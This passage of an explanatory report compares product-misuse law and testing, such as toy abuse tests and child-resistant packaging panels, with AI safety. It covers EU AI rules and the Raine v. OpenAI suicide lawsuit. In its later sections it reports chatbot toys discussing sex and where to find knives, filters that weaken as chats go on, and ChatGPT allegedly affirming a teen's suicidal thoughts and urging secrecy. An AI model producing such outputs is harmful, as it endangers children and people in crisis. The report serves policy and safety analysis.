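Judge O'Donnell, who dissented in *Moran*, accepted the general principles but pointed out that the makers in some earlier cases had known much more. A furniture polish company knew that 32 young children had swallowed its product and that ten of them had died. A maker of blasting caps kept statistics on the children its caps had injured. Records like these make foreseeability much easier to prove, but under the majority's test a claimant can succeed without them.

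### How far a warning protects the maker

Fabergé printed a flammability warning on its aerosol version of Tigress but not on the bottle of cologne that burned Moran. The court observed that because adding a warning costs only a little printing, it will almost always be right to warn people about a hidden danger. Maryland's highest court repeated this reasoning in a later opinion. But Open Casebook's *Products Liability* points out that if every maker warns about every small risk, people may become confused or stop paying attention.

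In its manual, Ford told owners that continuous driving above 90 miles per hour required "high-speed-capability tires", but did not tell them whether the Cougar's own tyres qualified. The Fifth Circuit found this warning inadequate. Ford also argued that the danger was obvious, especially to Leleux, who raced stock cars as an amateur. The judges accepted that any driver knows high speed is dangerous, but found that the specific risk of the tread coming off was not obvious and that Ford had to warn about that risk or remove it.

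*Lebouef* shows only that a vague warning is inadequate. The harder cases involve a clear warning that the user ignored. Under a comment in the Second Restatement, a seller who gave a warning could assume that people would read and follow it. Under the Third Restatement, however, a maker that can reasonably design a risk out of a product generally cannot leave a significant part of that risk in place and rely on a warning.

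The Supreme Court of Texas followed the newer approach in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic tried to fit a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel rim, despite a label warning never to do so, and the tyre exploded. The court upheld the finding that the tyre's design was defective because the maker could have used a safer design.

A clear warning helped the maker in *Kampen v. Isuzu*, another Fifth Circuit case. A man had jacked up a car and crawled underneath it, and the jack gave way. By then, Louisiana law held a maker liable only for harm that arose from a "reasonably anticipated use" of its product. A three-judge panel thought the man had finished using the jack once the car was up, so lying under the car was not a misuse of the jack. In 1998, the full court disagreed and ruled for Isuzu, relying on the company's express warnings against getting under the car.

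A warning can also protect a maker by showing what it intended. In a 1999 case about a BIC lighter that Justice Newman quoted, the court cited the packaging's warning, "Keep out of reach of children", as evidence that BIC did not intend children to play with the lighter. It held that BIC was not strictly liable even if it could have foreseen that they would. If liability depends on intended use, a maker can narrow its responsibility by writing a label. It doesn't have to show that the label was likely to change what people did, as it would if liability depended on foreseeable use.

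### Self-harm and crime

In 1980, a woman climbed into the boot of a 1973 Ford LTD, intending to die there, and closed the lid. She was trapped for nine days and later sued Ford because the boot could not be opened from the inside.

In *Daniell v. Ford Motor Co., Inc.* (1984), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico ruled for Ford without a trial. He found it unforeseeable as a matter of law that an adult would deliberately get into a car boot and shut the lid, noting that a boot's height and shape make this very difficult. He also held that the danger was too obvious to require a warning, and doubted that a warning would have stopped someone who meant to die.

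The judge in *Daniell* stressed that this was "not a case where a person inadvertently became trapped". A child trapped while playing hide-and-seek might have had a much stronger claim over the same missing part. Since September 2001, US safety rules have required new cars to have a release inside the boot, a change that followed a series of deaths of trapped children. *Daniell* is a single trial judge's decision about a storage space. It depended on how unlikely an adult was to use a boot in this way, and did not establish that makers can always ignore self-harm.

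Makers have had even more success in court when a third person used their product to commit a serious crime. In February 1993, terrorists set off a bomb under the World Trade Center, killing six people. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which owned the buildings, sued companies that it said had made the fertiliser in the bomb.

The Port Authority's case appeared to involve both a known risk and a cheap alternative design. It alleged that the companies had known for decades that people could turn fertiliser into explosives. A 1968 patent described an additive that would stop ammonium nitrate fertiliser from detonating, at little extra cost, and anyone had been free to use the method since 1985. Several European countries had restricted such fertilisers, and Peru had banned sales of the two types used in the bomb in 1992.

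In *Port Auths. of NY & NJ v. Arcadian Corp* (1999), the Third Circuit assumed the plaintiff's allegations were true and still upheld the dismissal of the case before trial. It reasoned that the fertiliser was harmless until the terrorists mixed it with other chemicals, and that makers have no duty to prevent a criminal misuse "entirely foreign" to a product's purpose.

The court also applied New Jersey and New York law separately. New Jersey holds makers responsible for misuse that is objectively foreseeable. The court decided that the attack was only a "remote or theoretical possibility", despite one terrorist bombing in the United States almost 30 years earlier, an accidental explosion 50 years earlier and scattered incidents abroad. It added that a company's actual knowledge of earlier bombings was irrelevant to whether the attack was objectively foreseeable.

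New York's rule limited makers' liability further. A maker was not liable when someone substantially altered its product and the alteration created the danger, even if the maker could have foreseen the alteration. The court cited a case in which someone put cyanide in Tylenol capsules and returned them to a shop shelf. The judges in that case found no duty to "anticipate and frustrate criminal tampering", even though someone had tampered with Tylenol four years earlier.

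The two states also differ over less dramatic conduct, such as an employer removing a machine's safety guard. In New Jersey, the maker may be liable if it should have foreseen the removal. New York's highest court rejected a claim of this kind in 1980, "however foreseeable that modification may have been".

The Third Circuit's reasoning about New Jersey law is hard to reconcile with *Moran*. The Maryland court did not treat 27 years without an accident as decisive, while the Third Circuit treated the rarity of earlier bombings as a reason to call the next one unforeseeable. So courts sometimes count rarity against foreseeability, particularly when the harm requires a deliberate crime.

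The Third Circuit stated its other reasons openly. It quoted a New Jersey decision that "Fairness, not foreseeability alone, is the test", and worried about exposing makers to endless liability. It also relied on a 1998 ruling that fertiliser makers could not have foreseen the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. But that attack came two years after the World Trade Center bombing, when a fertiliser bomb in an American city was no longer difficult to imagine. The judges in these cases seem to have called the misuse "unforeseeable" partly because they thought it unfair to make the company pay.

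### The European and international definitions

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish Guide 51 for committees that write safety standards. The 2014 edition defines misuse as reasonably foreseeable if it can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". A note extends this to all types of users, including children, elderly people and people with disabilities. A two-year-old playing with a lighter is clearly reasonably foreseeable misuse, even though the maker intended the lighter for adults.

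The definition sets no minimum frequency and does not distinguish careless misuse from criminal misuse. A committee still has to decide which behaviour is "readily predictable", and then estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. As in *Moran*, the frequency of a misuse affects the size of the risk once the committee has decided to consider it.

The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation has applied since December 2024 and allows authorities to act before anyone is hurt. A consumer product counts as safe only if it presents no risk, or minimal and acceptable risks, under "normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use". Anyone assessing a product must consider the risk to vulnerable consumers and whether children are likely to use something designed for adults. This rule settles, for European safety law, the question that divided the Pennsylvania judges in *Phillips*.

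The Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, deals with compensation after an injury. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products, expressly including software, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a court must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, extends this to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". Its examples are a machine operator who loses concentration and the foreseeable behaviour of groups such as children.

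According to the same recital, a company cannot make an otherwise defective product safe by adding a warning, or escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

The Directive also departs from the American decisions on crime. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the company's liability to the injured person stays the same, even if the act was a crime. A recital gives the example of a hacker exploiting a security weakness in a product. The claimant still has to prove that the weakness made the product less safe than the public was entitled to expect.

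## How do product regulators turn foreseeable abuse into a test?

Courts usually decide whether a misuse was foreseeable after someone has been hurt. Regulators can decide earlier, by specifying exactly how a laboratory must mistreat a product. A maker that objects to the test then has to persuade the regulator to change the rule for everyone, because arguing that its own customers are gentler isn't enough.

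### Dropping, twisting and biting toys

US toy rules are a simple example of abuse testing, in which a laboratory imitates rough or wrong handling. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Test methods for simulating use and abuse of toys and other articles* describes how to simulate "normal and reasonably foreseeable use, damage, or abuse" of toys meant for children aged 18 to 36 months.

To test a toy for foreseeable abuse, a laboratory drops it four times from 3 feet, at random angles, onto vinyl tile laid over concrete, and inspects it after each fall. The laboratory then takes any part that a child could grip with finger and thumb, or with teeth, and twists it in both directions with 3 inch-pounds of torque (the twist from a three-pound force on a one-inch lever) before pulling it with a force of 15 pounds. It presses a metal disc with 25 pounds of force against any surface that did not land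 flat in the drops. If a part is small enough to go into a child's mouth, the laboratory squeezes it between two metal plates with 50 pounds of force for ten seconds to simulate a bite. The toy fails if these tests expose a hazard that other rules prohibit, such as a sharp wire.

The Code of Federal Regulations has different figures for babies' toys, and its 2017 edition gives a third set for ages three to eight:

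| Test | 18 months or less | Over 18 to 36 months | Over 36 to 96 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops | 10 from 4.5 feet | 4 from 3 feet | 4 from 3 feet |
| Twist | 2 inch-pounds | 3 inch-pounds | 4 inch-pounds |
| Pull | 10 pounds | 15 pounds | 15 pounds |
| Compression | 20 pounds | 25 pounds | 30 pounds |
| Bite | 25 pounds | 50 pounds | 100 pounds, only for toys meant for the mouth |

The forces mostly rise with age, as children get stronger, but babies' toys have to survive more drops from a greater height. The figures are partly a matter of convention, since they differ between Europe and the United States even though babies in both places presumably throw things in much the same way. A table from STC, a testing laboratory, gives the European drop test as five falls from 85 centimetres, while the American test for a baby's toy is ten falls from 137 centimetres.

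The US test does not depend on how many toddlers bite with a force of 50 pounds, or how often. The force has a fixed limit, but within it the laboratory has to test the worst case by looking for the toy's weak point. Under a general instruction in the 2021 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, if a test can be applied in more than one way, the laboratory must use the point or direction that produces the most severe conditions.

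The method works because forces can be ranked. A teddy bear's arm that survives a 15-pound pull will almost certainly survive a 5-pound one, so the 15-pound test also covers all children who pull less hard.

### Testing packaging on real children

The Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970 defines special packaging as packaging that is significantly difficult for children under five to open and "not difficult for normal adults to use properly". The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which administers the Act, requires one test for each half of that definition. A machine would be a poor substitute for a child in the first test, because opening a medicine bottle takes skill as well as strength.

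The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Testing procedure for special packaging* scripts the child test. The test starts with 50 children aged 42 to 51 months from at least five sites. A tester takes them two at a time to a quiet place they know, such as a room in their nursery school, hands them identical packages and says, "Please try to open this for me." The children are allowed to talk, copy each other and bang the package on the floor. The tester gently encourages any child who gives up, but must not call the test a game or offer a reward.

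If either child has not opened their package after five minutes, the tester opens another one in front of them, at normal speed and without explaining how. If either has not tried using their teeth, the tester adds, "You can use your teeth if you want to." The children then get another five minutes.

At least 85% of the children must fail to open the package in the first five minutes, and at least 80% must fail over the full ten. A clear result can end the test after one group of 50. Otherwise the tester adds further groups, up to a total of 200 children:

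| Children tested so far | Openings in first 5 minutes: pass | Fail | Openings in full 10 minutes: pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 or fewer | 11 or more | 5 or fewer | 15 or more |
| 100 | 10 or fewer | 19 or more | 15 or fewer | 25 or more |
| 150 | 18 or fewer | 26 or more | 25 or fewer | 35 or more |
| 200 | 30 or fewer | 31 or more | 40 or fewer | 41 or more |

If the number of children who open the package falls between the pass and fail limits, the tester needs another 50 children. Suppose exactly 15% of all children could open a package within five minutes. On the five-minute criterion alone, the first group of 50 would pass the package about 5% of the time, fail it about 12% of the time, and give an inconclusive result about 83% of the time.

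In the test for child-resistant packaging, the tester shows the children how to open the package and then suggests biting it, which is the kind of prompting a chatbot developer might complain led the system on. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995), the notice that announced the current rules, explains that children often use their teeth at home but may feel inhibited in front of a strange adult, so the suggestion corrects for the artificial setting. Some commenters complained that children put the package straight into their mouths and ignored the demonstration, and they wanted the tester to mention teeth before it. The Commission refused because nobody knew how the change would affect the results, and it did not want to make the test harder or easier without a demonstrated need.

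Commenters also pointed out that two-year-olds were involved in almost half of poisoning incidents, and asked for a younger panel or an easier test. The Commission replied that the Act protects all children under five, and that the panel already left out the most capable of them, those aged 52 to 59 months. The panel therefore doesn't represent the children who get poisoned. It relies on the same kind of ranking as the toy tests, since a two-year-old probably can't open a cap that a child of nearly four can't open.

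In tests of blister packs for pills, a child counts as a failure if they get at more than eight pills or enough to seriously harm a 25-pound child, whichever is fewer. Most children on the panel weigh more than that, so the test combines an older child's dexterity with a younger child's vulnerability to poison.

The adult test uses 100 people aged 50 to 70, including 70 women. Each has five minutes to open the package by following the printed instructions, then one minute to open and properly close an identical one. At least 90 must succeed at both. People who can't open the package in the first five minutes try two ordinary containers, and the tester leaves them out of the results if they can't manage those either.

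The child test guards against the equivalent of a chatbot's harmful outputs, and the adult test guards against the equivalent of its over-refusals. A bottle with its lid welded on would pass the child test but fail the adult test, because no adult could open it to take the medicine.

The adult test also protects children, because some people leave child-resistant caps off or replace them when they are difficult to use. The Consumer Product Safety Commission cited a survey of about 3,000 consumers in which 313 had left such a cap off, and 42% of them said they did so because it was difficult to use. Of the 232 who had replaced one with an ordinary cap, 59% gave the same reason. In a study of young children who swallowed medicines, 17% of the medicines had come in child-resistant packaging that was no longer properly secured.

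The Commission estimated that misused packaging stops fewer than 9% of children. Suppose, with invented figures, that one cap stops 95% of children in the laboratory but a third of households leave it loose, while another stops only 85% but one household in twenty leaves it loose. If loose caps stop 9% of children, the first cap stops about 66% of children across all homes and the second about 81%, so more children would be poisoned with the first cap despite its better laboratory score.

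A better design could make a package both easier for adults to use and harder for children to open, though some commenters warned that packages easier for adults would be easier for children too. In the Commission's own tests of newer reclosable designs, 95% to 99% of people aged 60 to 75 could use the packages, which kept out 97% to 100% of children.

### Who is a normal adult?

Before the 1995 revision, the adult panel consisted of 100 people aged 18 to 45, who had five minutes to open and close the package. Packages that passed could still be hard to use. When 800 people in that age group tried typical designs, between 22% and 64% called them difficult, depending on the type. Up to 44% of people aged 61 to 75 could not open packages that met the standard.

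In 1990, the Commission proposed replacing the panel with people aged 60 to 75 and shortening the time limit. It approved a version of the rule in early 1995, but a new industry group, the Coalition for Responsible Packaging, then circulated fresh objections. The Commission delayed publication and held a hearing.

One objection was that older people were not "normal adults". The Act lets companies sell one size of many products in ordinary packaging, for "elderly or handicapped persons" who cannot use the child-resistant kind. Some companies took this to mean that Congress had divided adults into three groups (the normal, the elderly and the disabled) and that only the first group belonged on the panel.

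The Consumer Product Safety Commission answered that the exemption was for people who could not open the packaging, whatever their age. A Senate report on the Act had described normal adults as "the broad range of the adult population" without handicaps that hindered their use of the packaging. Congress had considered requiring child-resistant packaging for only one package size, meant for homes with young children. It chose a broader requirement, so it must have expected people well past child-rearing age to use the packaging.

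Another commenter asked how testing the extremes could reveal the norm. The Commission's staff replied that a norm in that sense is a single point. The average American adult was 41 and the most common age was 29, but a panel of only 41-year-olds or only 29-year-olds would reveal little about everyone else.

One company suggested giving older volunteers the package first and excluding anyone who couldn't open it. The Commission pointed out that every package would then score 100%. For a similar reason, it refused to exclude people who gave up within two minutes. Someone who quits during a test will probably quit at home too, and may then leave the cap off. A chatbot developer makes the same mistake if it excludes every user who gets a harmful answer because it assumes normal users don't get them.

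The Commission also had an argument for testing older people that did not depend on what "normal" means. Being able to open a package in five minutes does not show that it was easy, and asking participants how difficult they found it would have made the results less objective and more variable. But if most older people can open a package quickly, younger people are unlikely to find it difficult, so the Commission used the older panel as a proxy for ease of use among all adults.

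Several commenters wanted to match each panel to the ages of a product's actual users. The Commission refused, partly because the same type of package often holds different products and anyone can buy them. It also noted that nobody had said how to identify those users, and predicted that trying to do so would be "a never-ending source of dispute and uncertainty". Using one panel for every product made the test less realistic for any single product, but it stopped companies from disputing the panel every time they failed the test.

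Industry did win a concession on age. Commenters asked the Commission to drop people aged 71 to 75, saying that their results varied too much and that a random sample would contain too many of them. The Commission still thought a panel of 60- to 75-year-olds would be lawful, but settled on 50 to 70 to reduce the burden on companies. The Coalition endorsed the new range. To see how much the choice mattered, the Commission had gone back to its tests from the 1980s. These are the results for the two packages that older people found hardest to open:

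| Age of panel | Package A | Package B |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 45 | 95.3% | 92.5% |
| 51 to 70 | 79.8% | 76.8% |
| 61 to 75 | 76.3% | 76.0% |

Both packages pass only with the youngest of the three panels. The compromise therefore made little difference to the worst designs, although the Commission accepted that some borderline packages might now pass.

### The odds of passing

Commenters told the Commission that 95% of adults would have to be able to use a package for it to pass consistently. The arithmetic supports them. If each adult succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least 90 out of 100 succeed is:

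P(pass) = Σ C(100, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(100 − k), for k from 90 to 100

Here C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 100.

| Share of all adults who can use the package | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.6% |
| 85% | 10% |
| 90% | 58% |
| 95% | 99% |

A package that exactly meets the standard will fail about four times in ten because of who happens to be on the test panel, so a careful maker has to aim well above 90%. Packages below the standard also sometimes pass by chance. CPSC does not approve packaging before it goes on sale, and anyone who follows the procedure can run the test. A maker that tested an 85% package five times, with a new panel each time, would have about a 41% chance of passing at least once.

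As a remedy, the Commission's staff had proposed testing borderline packages on extra panels of 100 adults, up to 400 people in total, similar to the sequential child test. Companies objected to the cost, and the Commission dropped the idea. It reasoned that borderline packages were not its main concern and that a single panel would reject the packages that were hardest to use. The table supports this, since a package that only 80% of adults can use has less than a 1% chance of passing.

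### Toys that talk

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that surveys the toy market every year, tested toys containing AI chatbots for the first time in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). The group reported that safeguards varied and "at times, can break down entirely" (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). One toy discussed sexual topics at length and brought up ideas the testers had not mentioned.

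The group tested seven AI toys in 2026, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The GoLabs AI Panda, a $120 stuffed toy, listed ten places to look for knives at home and explained how to light a match. Alilo's Smart AI Bunny, sold for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running. The safety filters on both toys became less reliable as conversations went on.

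Other testers have found similar problems. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the risk of AI toys "Unacceptable" after testing three of them: Grem, Bondu and Miko 3. NBC News was easily able to get a plush cat to describe historical atrocities in graphic detail, as Tangermann (2026) reports in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*.

The toy panda could pass every drop, twist and bite test in the federal rules and still tell a child where to find the knives. Adding a conversation to the laboratory's tests would help, but conversations can't be ranked by force, so no single "most severe" question covers all the milder ones. A toy that refuses a blunt question about sex may still bring up the subject half an hour into a chat about something else. Testers therefore have to sample many topics and many lengths of conversation. The packaging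 test's ten-minute limit might be too short for toys whose filters weaken over time.

The toys' answers also vary. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* quotes PIRG's warning that such toys "won't typically respond the same way twice". This is less of an obstacle, because a tester can repeat a conversation just as the packaging test repeats the attempt with many children.

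Replacing the adult researcher with a real child is harder when testing a talking toy than when testing packaging. A laboratory can leave the poison out of a bottle so that a child who opens it comes to no harm, but a child who gets a toy to talk about bondage has already been exposed to the harmful content. Tests of talking toys will therefore probably continue to rely on adults or programs playing children.

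Regulators and retailers have so far found it easier to stop sales than to write a test. A California law will soon ban the sale of AI chatbot toys for four years, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*. The ban starts on 1 January and covers toys for children under 16, according to Toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026).

In November 2026, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay not to sell AI toys until independent testing showed they were safe. Amazon has since removed many of them. Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, quotes the company as saying that brands must now be "pre-approved and meet additional safety and privacy requirements". Rachel Franz of Fairplay, one of the groups that made the request, told Giella it was unclear how the approval would work.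 A promise of independent testing leaves the main choices about the test undecided, including who plays the child, how long they play, and how many bad answers a toy may give.

The packaging rules are sensible about who should do the testing. CPSC holds the company that fills the bottle responsible, even if another company made the bottle. Many AI toys combine one company's toy with another's chatbot. The November letter mentioned a plush bunny, marketed for ages three and up, that could connect to ChatGPT, which requires users to be at least 13. If regulators followed the packaging rules, the toy company would have to test the finished bunny and could not rely on the chatbot developer's results.

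The comparison fails in two other ways. First, young children do not share working attacks on any scale. The packaging test allows for a little copying, since the children watch each other and then the tester. But a four-year-old who learns to open a cap can teach only a few friends, who still need the strength and coordination to do it. A sentence that defeats a chatbot's filter may work for anyone who can type it, and one person can post it for millions. A rule that 80% of users must fail would offer little protection if the other 20% could publish their method. This matters more for a chatbot used by teenagers than for a toy used by three-year-olds.

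A bottle cap also stays the same after it passes its test. CPSC recommends testing again if a company changes the material, the manufacturing process or the contents, or receives complaints. The company behind an AI toy can remotely change how a toy already in a child's bedroom behaves, by updating the software or switching to another model.

An update can make a talking toy safer. FoloToy suspended sales of its Kumma teddy bear in 2025 after PIRG found that it would talk at length about sex and say where to find knives. In the 2026 tests, the bear cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Alilo also promised a "rigorous and detailed" review after its bunny failed in 2025, but the bunny failed again. The packaging rules took 15 years to change, from the Commission's first notice in 1983 to the date in 1998 when companies had to comply. A talking toy can change overnight, so a pass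 is weak evidence about next month's version unless somebody repeats the test after each update.

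## How are foreseeable-misuse rules applied to AI systems?

The European Union has an AI law that covers foreseeable misuse. In the United States, the issue has come up in lawsuits against OpenAI, whose lawyers have said that a teenager who died by suicide misused ChatGPT.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse in Article 3(13) as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". Recital 65, an explanatory paragraph in the Act, repeats Guide 51's phrase "readily predictable human behaviour", which providers should apply to the particular system. A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

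Guide 51 mentions only human behaviour. The AI Act adds other systems, so it also covers inputs that no person would type, such as thousands of requests that a badly configured program sends to a chatbot overnight.

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify the foreseeable risks of using it as intended, estimate the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse, add any risks discovered after release, and take measures against them. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

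Unlike the US packaging rules, Article 9 contains no pass mark. The provider tests its system against thresholds it has set in advance to suit the intended purpose. The provider has to assess misuse, but the article sets no numerical limit on how often a misused system may fail.

Providers don't have to retrain a system to withstand misuse, although Recital 65 encourages them to consider it. They might instead filter the outputs, restrict access or warn the organisations that use the system.

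These duties apply only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as sorting job applicants and grading exams. Annex I lists laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), AI in the Annex I group is high-risk only if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess that product.

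A chatbot offered for general conversation is usually in neither group, so Article 9 does not apply to it, even if its misuse is predictable. Article 9 might cover a talking toy. The European Commission would treat software as a safety component if its failure could endanger someone's health, and it counts serious psychological trauma as harm to health. But Article 9 would apply only if the toy also required an outside assessment.

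The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties just before the first of them were due to start. It also added a ban:

| Rule | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
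| Ban on AI that makes intimate images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

Most high-risk systems already on the market by the new dates will be exempt until their design changes significantly.

The new ban relies on foreseeable misuse and, unlike Article 9, applies to general chatbots and image generators. A company may not market a system whose intended purpose is to make such material. It also may not market a system that lacks adequate safeguards if the material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification". The safeguards must reliably prevent that outcome, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and correct any misuse that people observe or report.

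The word "reproducible" is the important one for an evaluator. A prompt that works nearly every time would probably be enough, even if few users have thought of it, but a single image that nobody could obtain again probably would not. The law does not specify how many attempts a tester may make or how many must succeed. It requires technical safety measures, so a company cannot rely only on terms of service that forbid such images.

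The European Union made its AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. Unlike outside testers, the Office can order a company to give it access to a system, explain how the system works and preserve data.

### What is a general chatbot for?

Under Article 3(12) of the EU AI Act, a system's intended purpose is the use that its provider specifies in the instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation. This definition works well for software that grades exams but is harder to apply to a chatbot that its maker promotes as useful for almost anything.

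If an AI system's purpose is as broad as its advertising, very little counts as misuse, because homework help, medical questions and late-night companionship are all intended uses. A company can turn any dangerous use into misuse by adding a sentence to its terms of service if those terms alone set the purpose. But the definition of purpose includes advertising, which limits how far a company can narrow it this way. A company that promotes a teenage version with alerts for parents would struggle to argue that teenagers in distress fall outside the system's purpose.

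The boundary between intended use and foreseeable misuse has less effect on the duties of a high-risk system's provider, because Article 9 covers both. It matters more when deciding whether a system is high-risk at all. For example, an employer might paste job applications into a general chatbot and ask for a ranking. Recruitment is a high-risk use, but the chatbot's maker may never have offered it for that purpose.

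Under Article 25, a company that gives a general system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then help by supplying documentation, disclosing known weaknesses and giving access for testing. It can avoid this obligation by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A disclaimer therefore has more effect here than a warning label usually does in product liability law.

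Article 9 also requires the risk that remains after all safety measures (the "residual risk") to be "acceptable". One proposed reading borrows the safety engineering principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this reading, the provider considers what a reasonable company that understood its users would expect them to do, then adds safeguards until the next one would cost far more than the risk reduction justifies.

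A busy doctor may accept an AI system's suggested diagnoses without checking them, which is misuse, though not malicious. If a confirmation step would prevent many of the resulting errors at little cost, the provider should add it. If only a very expensive redesign would prevent the last few, the provider could argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. But the measures Article 9 requires must reflect the state of the art, so a weakness that nobody can fix today may become unacceptable once competitors learn how to fix it.

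This reading gives a rare misuse some weight without letting it dominate the assessment, much as judges balanced risks and precautions in *Moran*. It is less helpful when the harm is hard to compare with a cost. The AI Act covers fundamental rights as well as physical safety, but engineers have no agreed way to decide how much discrimination is "as low as reasonably practicable". The provider, which has an obvious interest in the answer, makes the first judgement.

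### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, the kind that chatbots run on. Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter covers only the most capable models, those that could cause harm on a very large scale.

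Under the code, evaluators must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the attackers relevant to the risk. Typing in a few offensive questions, for example, does not test whether a skilled group could retrain the model to help with a cyberattack. Evaluators must also test the model in the way people are expected to use it, such as by giving it the same tools.

Developers who follow this chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other large-scale risks. The risk to a teenager in crisis does not fit easily into this framework, because it affects one person and no one is carrying out an attack. Yet most lawsuits over chatbots concern people in distress. In Europe, such cases may depend more on the new Product Liability Directive than on the AI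 Act's misuse provisions.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August.

In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, affirmed his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and urged him to hide his plans from his family. They claim, under both strict liability and negligence, that the product was defectively designed and lacked adequate warnings. They argue that his death was "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case" but the predictable result of features meant to create emotional dependence, including a memory for personal details and a tendency to agree with the user.

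In November 2025, OpenAI responded to the lawsuit over Adam's suicide by arguing that the harm resulted from his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". It relied on terms of use that forbid teenagers to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and forbid anyone to bypass its protections or use it for suicide or self-harm (Lawler, 2025, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT*).

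OpenAI's lawyers said that ChatGPT had pointed Adam Raine to sources of help more than 100 times and that he had repeatedly disguised his intentions (The Decoder, *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations*).

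OpenAI's list combines several defences. "Unauthorized" use breaks the company's rules and "unintended" use departs from its purposes, but neither is usually enough to defeat a modern product liability claim. Under California's standard jury instruction on misuse, jurors decide whether the misuse was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. The important claim in OpenAI's answer is therefore that the misuse was "unforeseeable", which is also the hardest claim to defend. A company that bans the use of its product for self-harm, and builds the product to refer people to help, clearly expects some users to bring up the subject.

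OpenAI could argue more narrowly that it foresaw suicidal users but not one who would work so persistently around its safeguards. The complaint gives this some support. Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable* points out that Adam routinely told ChatGPT he was asking for fiction he hoped to write, but it still concludes that the alleged facts "do not look good for OpenAI". A company that knows people use such pretexts would find it hard to call this one unforeseeable.

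A jury also couldn't judge the 100 referrals without knowing how many of Adam's messages called for one and what ChatGPT wrote afterwards. The later messages matter because his parents' main complaint is that the conversations continued. The referrals may help OpenAI more on causation, by suggesting that he would have come to harm whatever ChatGPT had written. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, predicts that negligence and wrongful death claims against AI companies will depend on causation.

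The messages in *Raine* came from a real teenager, so OpenAI can only argue that users aren't supposed to write such messages, not that they never do. But a lawsuit is no better than a red team at showing how often a failure happens, because families sue after serious harm has occurred.

By December 2026, 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI were before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Most allege strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would mean strict product liability doesn't apply. The families reply that the company's design choices are product defects. If OpenAI wins this point, the families could still pursue negligence claims, where foreseeability also matters.

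The misuse defence will fit less well in cases where the trouble allegedly began with ordinary use. The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, says his son used ChatGPT for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. According to the lawsuit, the conversations changed after Mathias mentioned a book about the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius. ChatGPT then allegedly took on the role of a philosophy mentor, brought up existential ideas unprompted and later romanticised death.

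### Oregon's lawsuit

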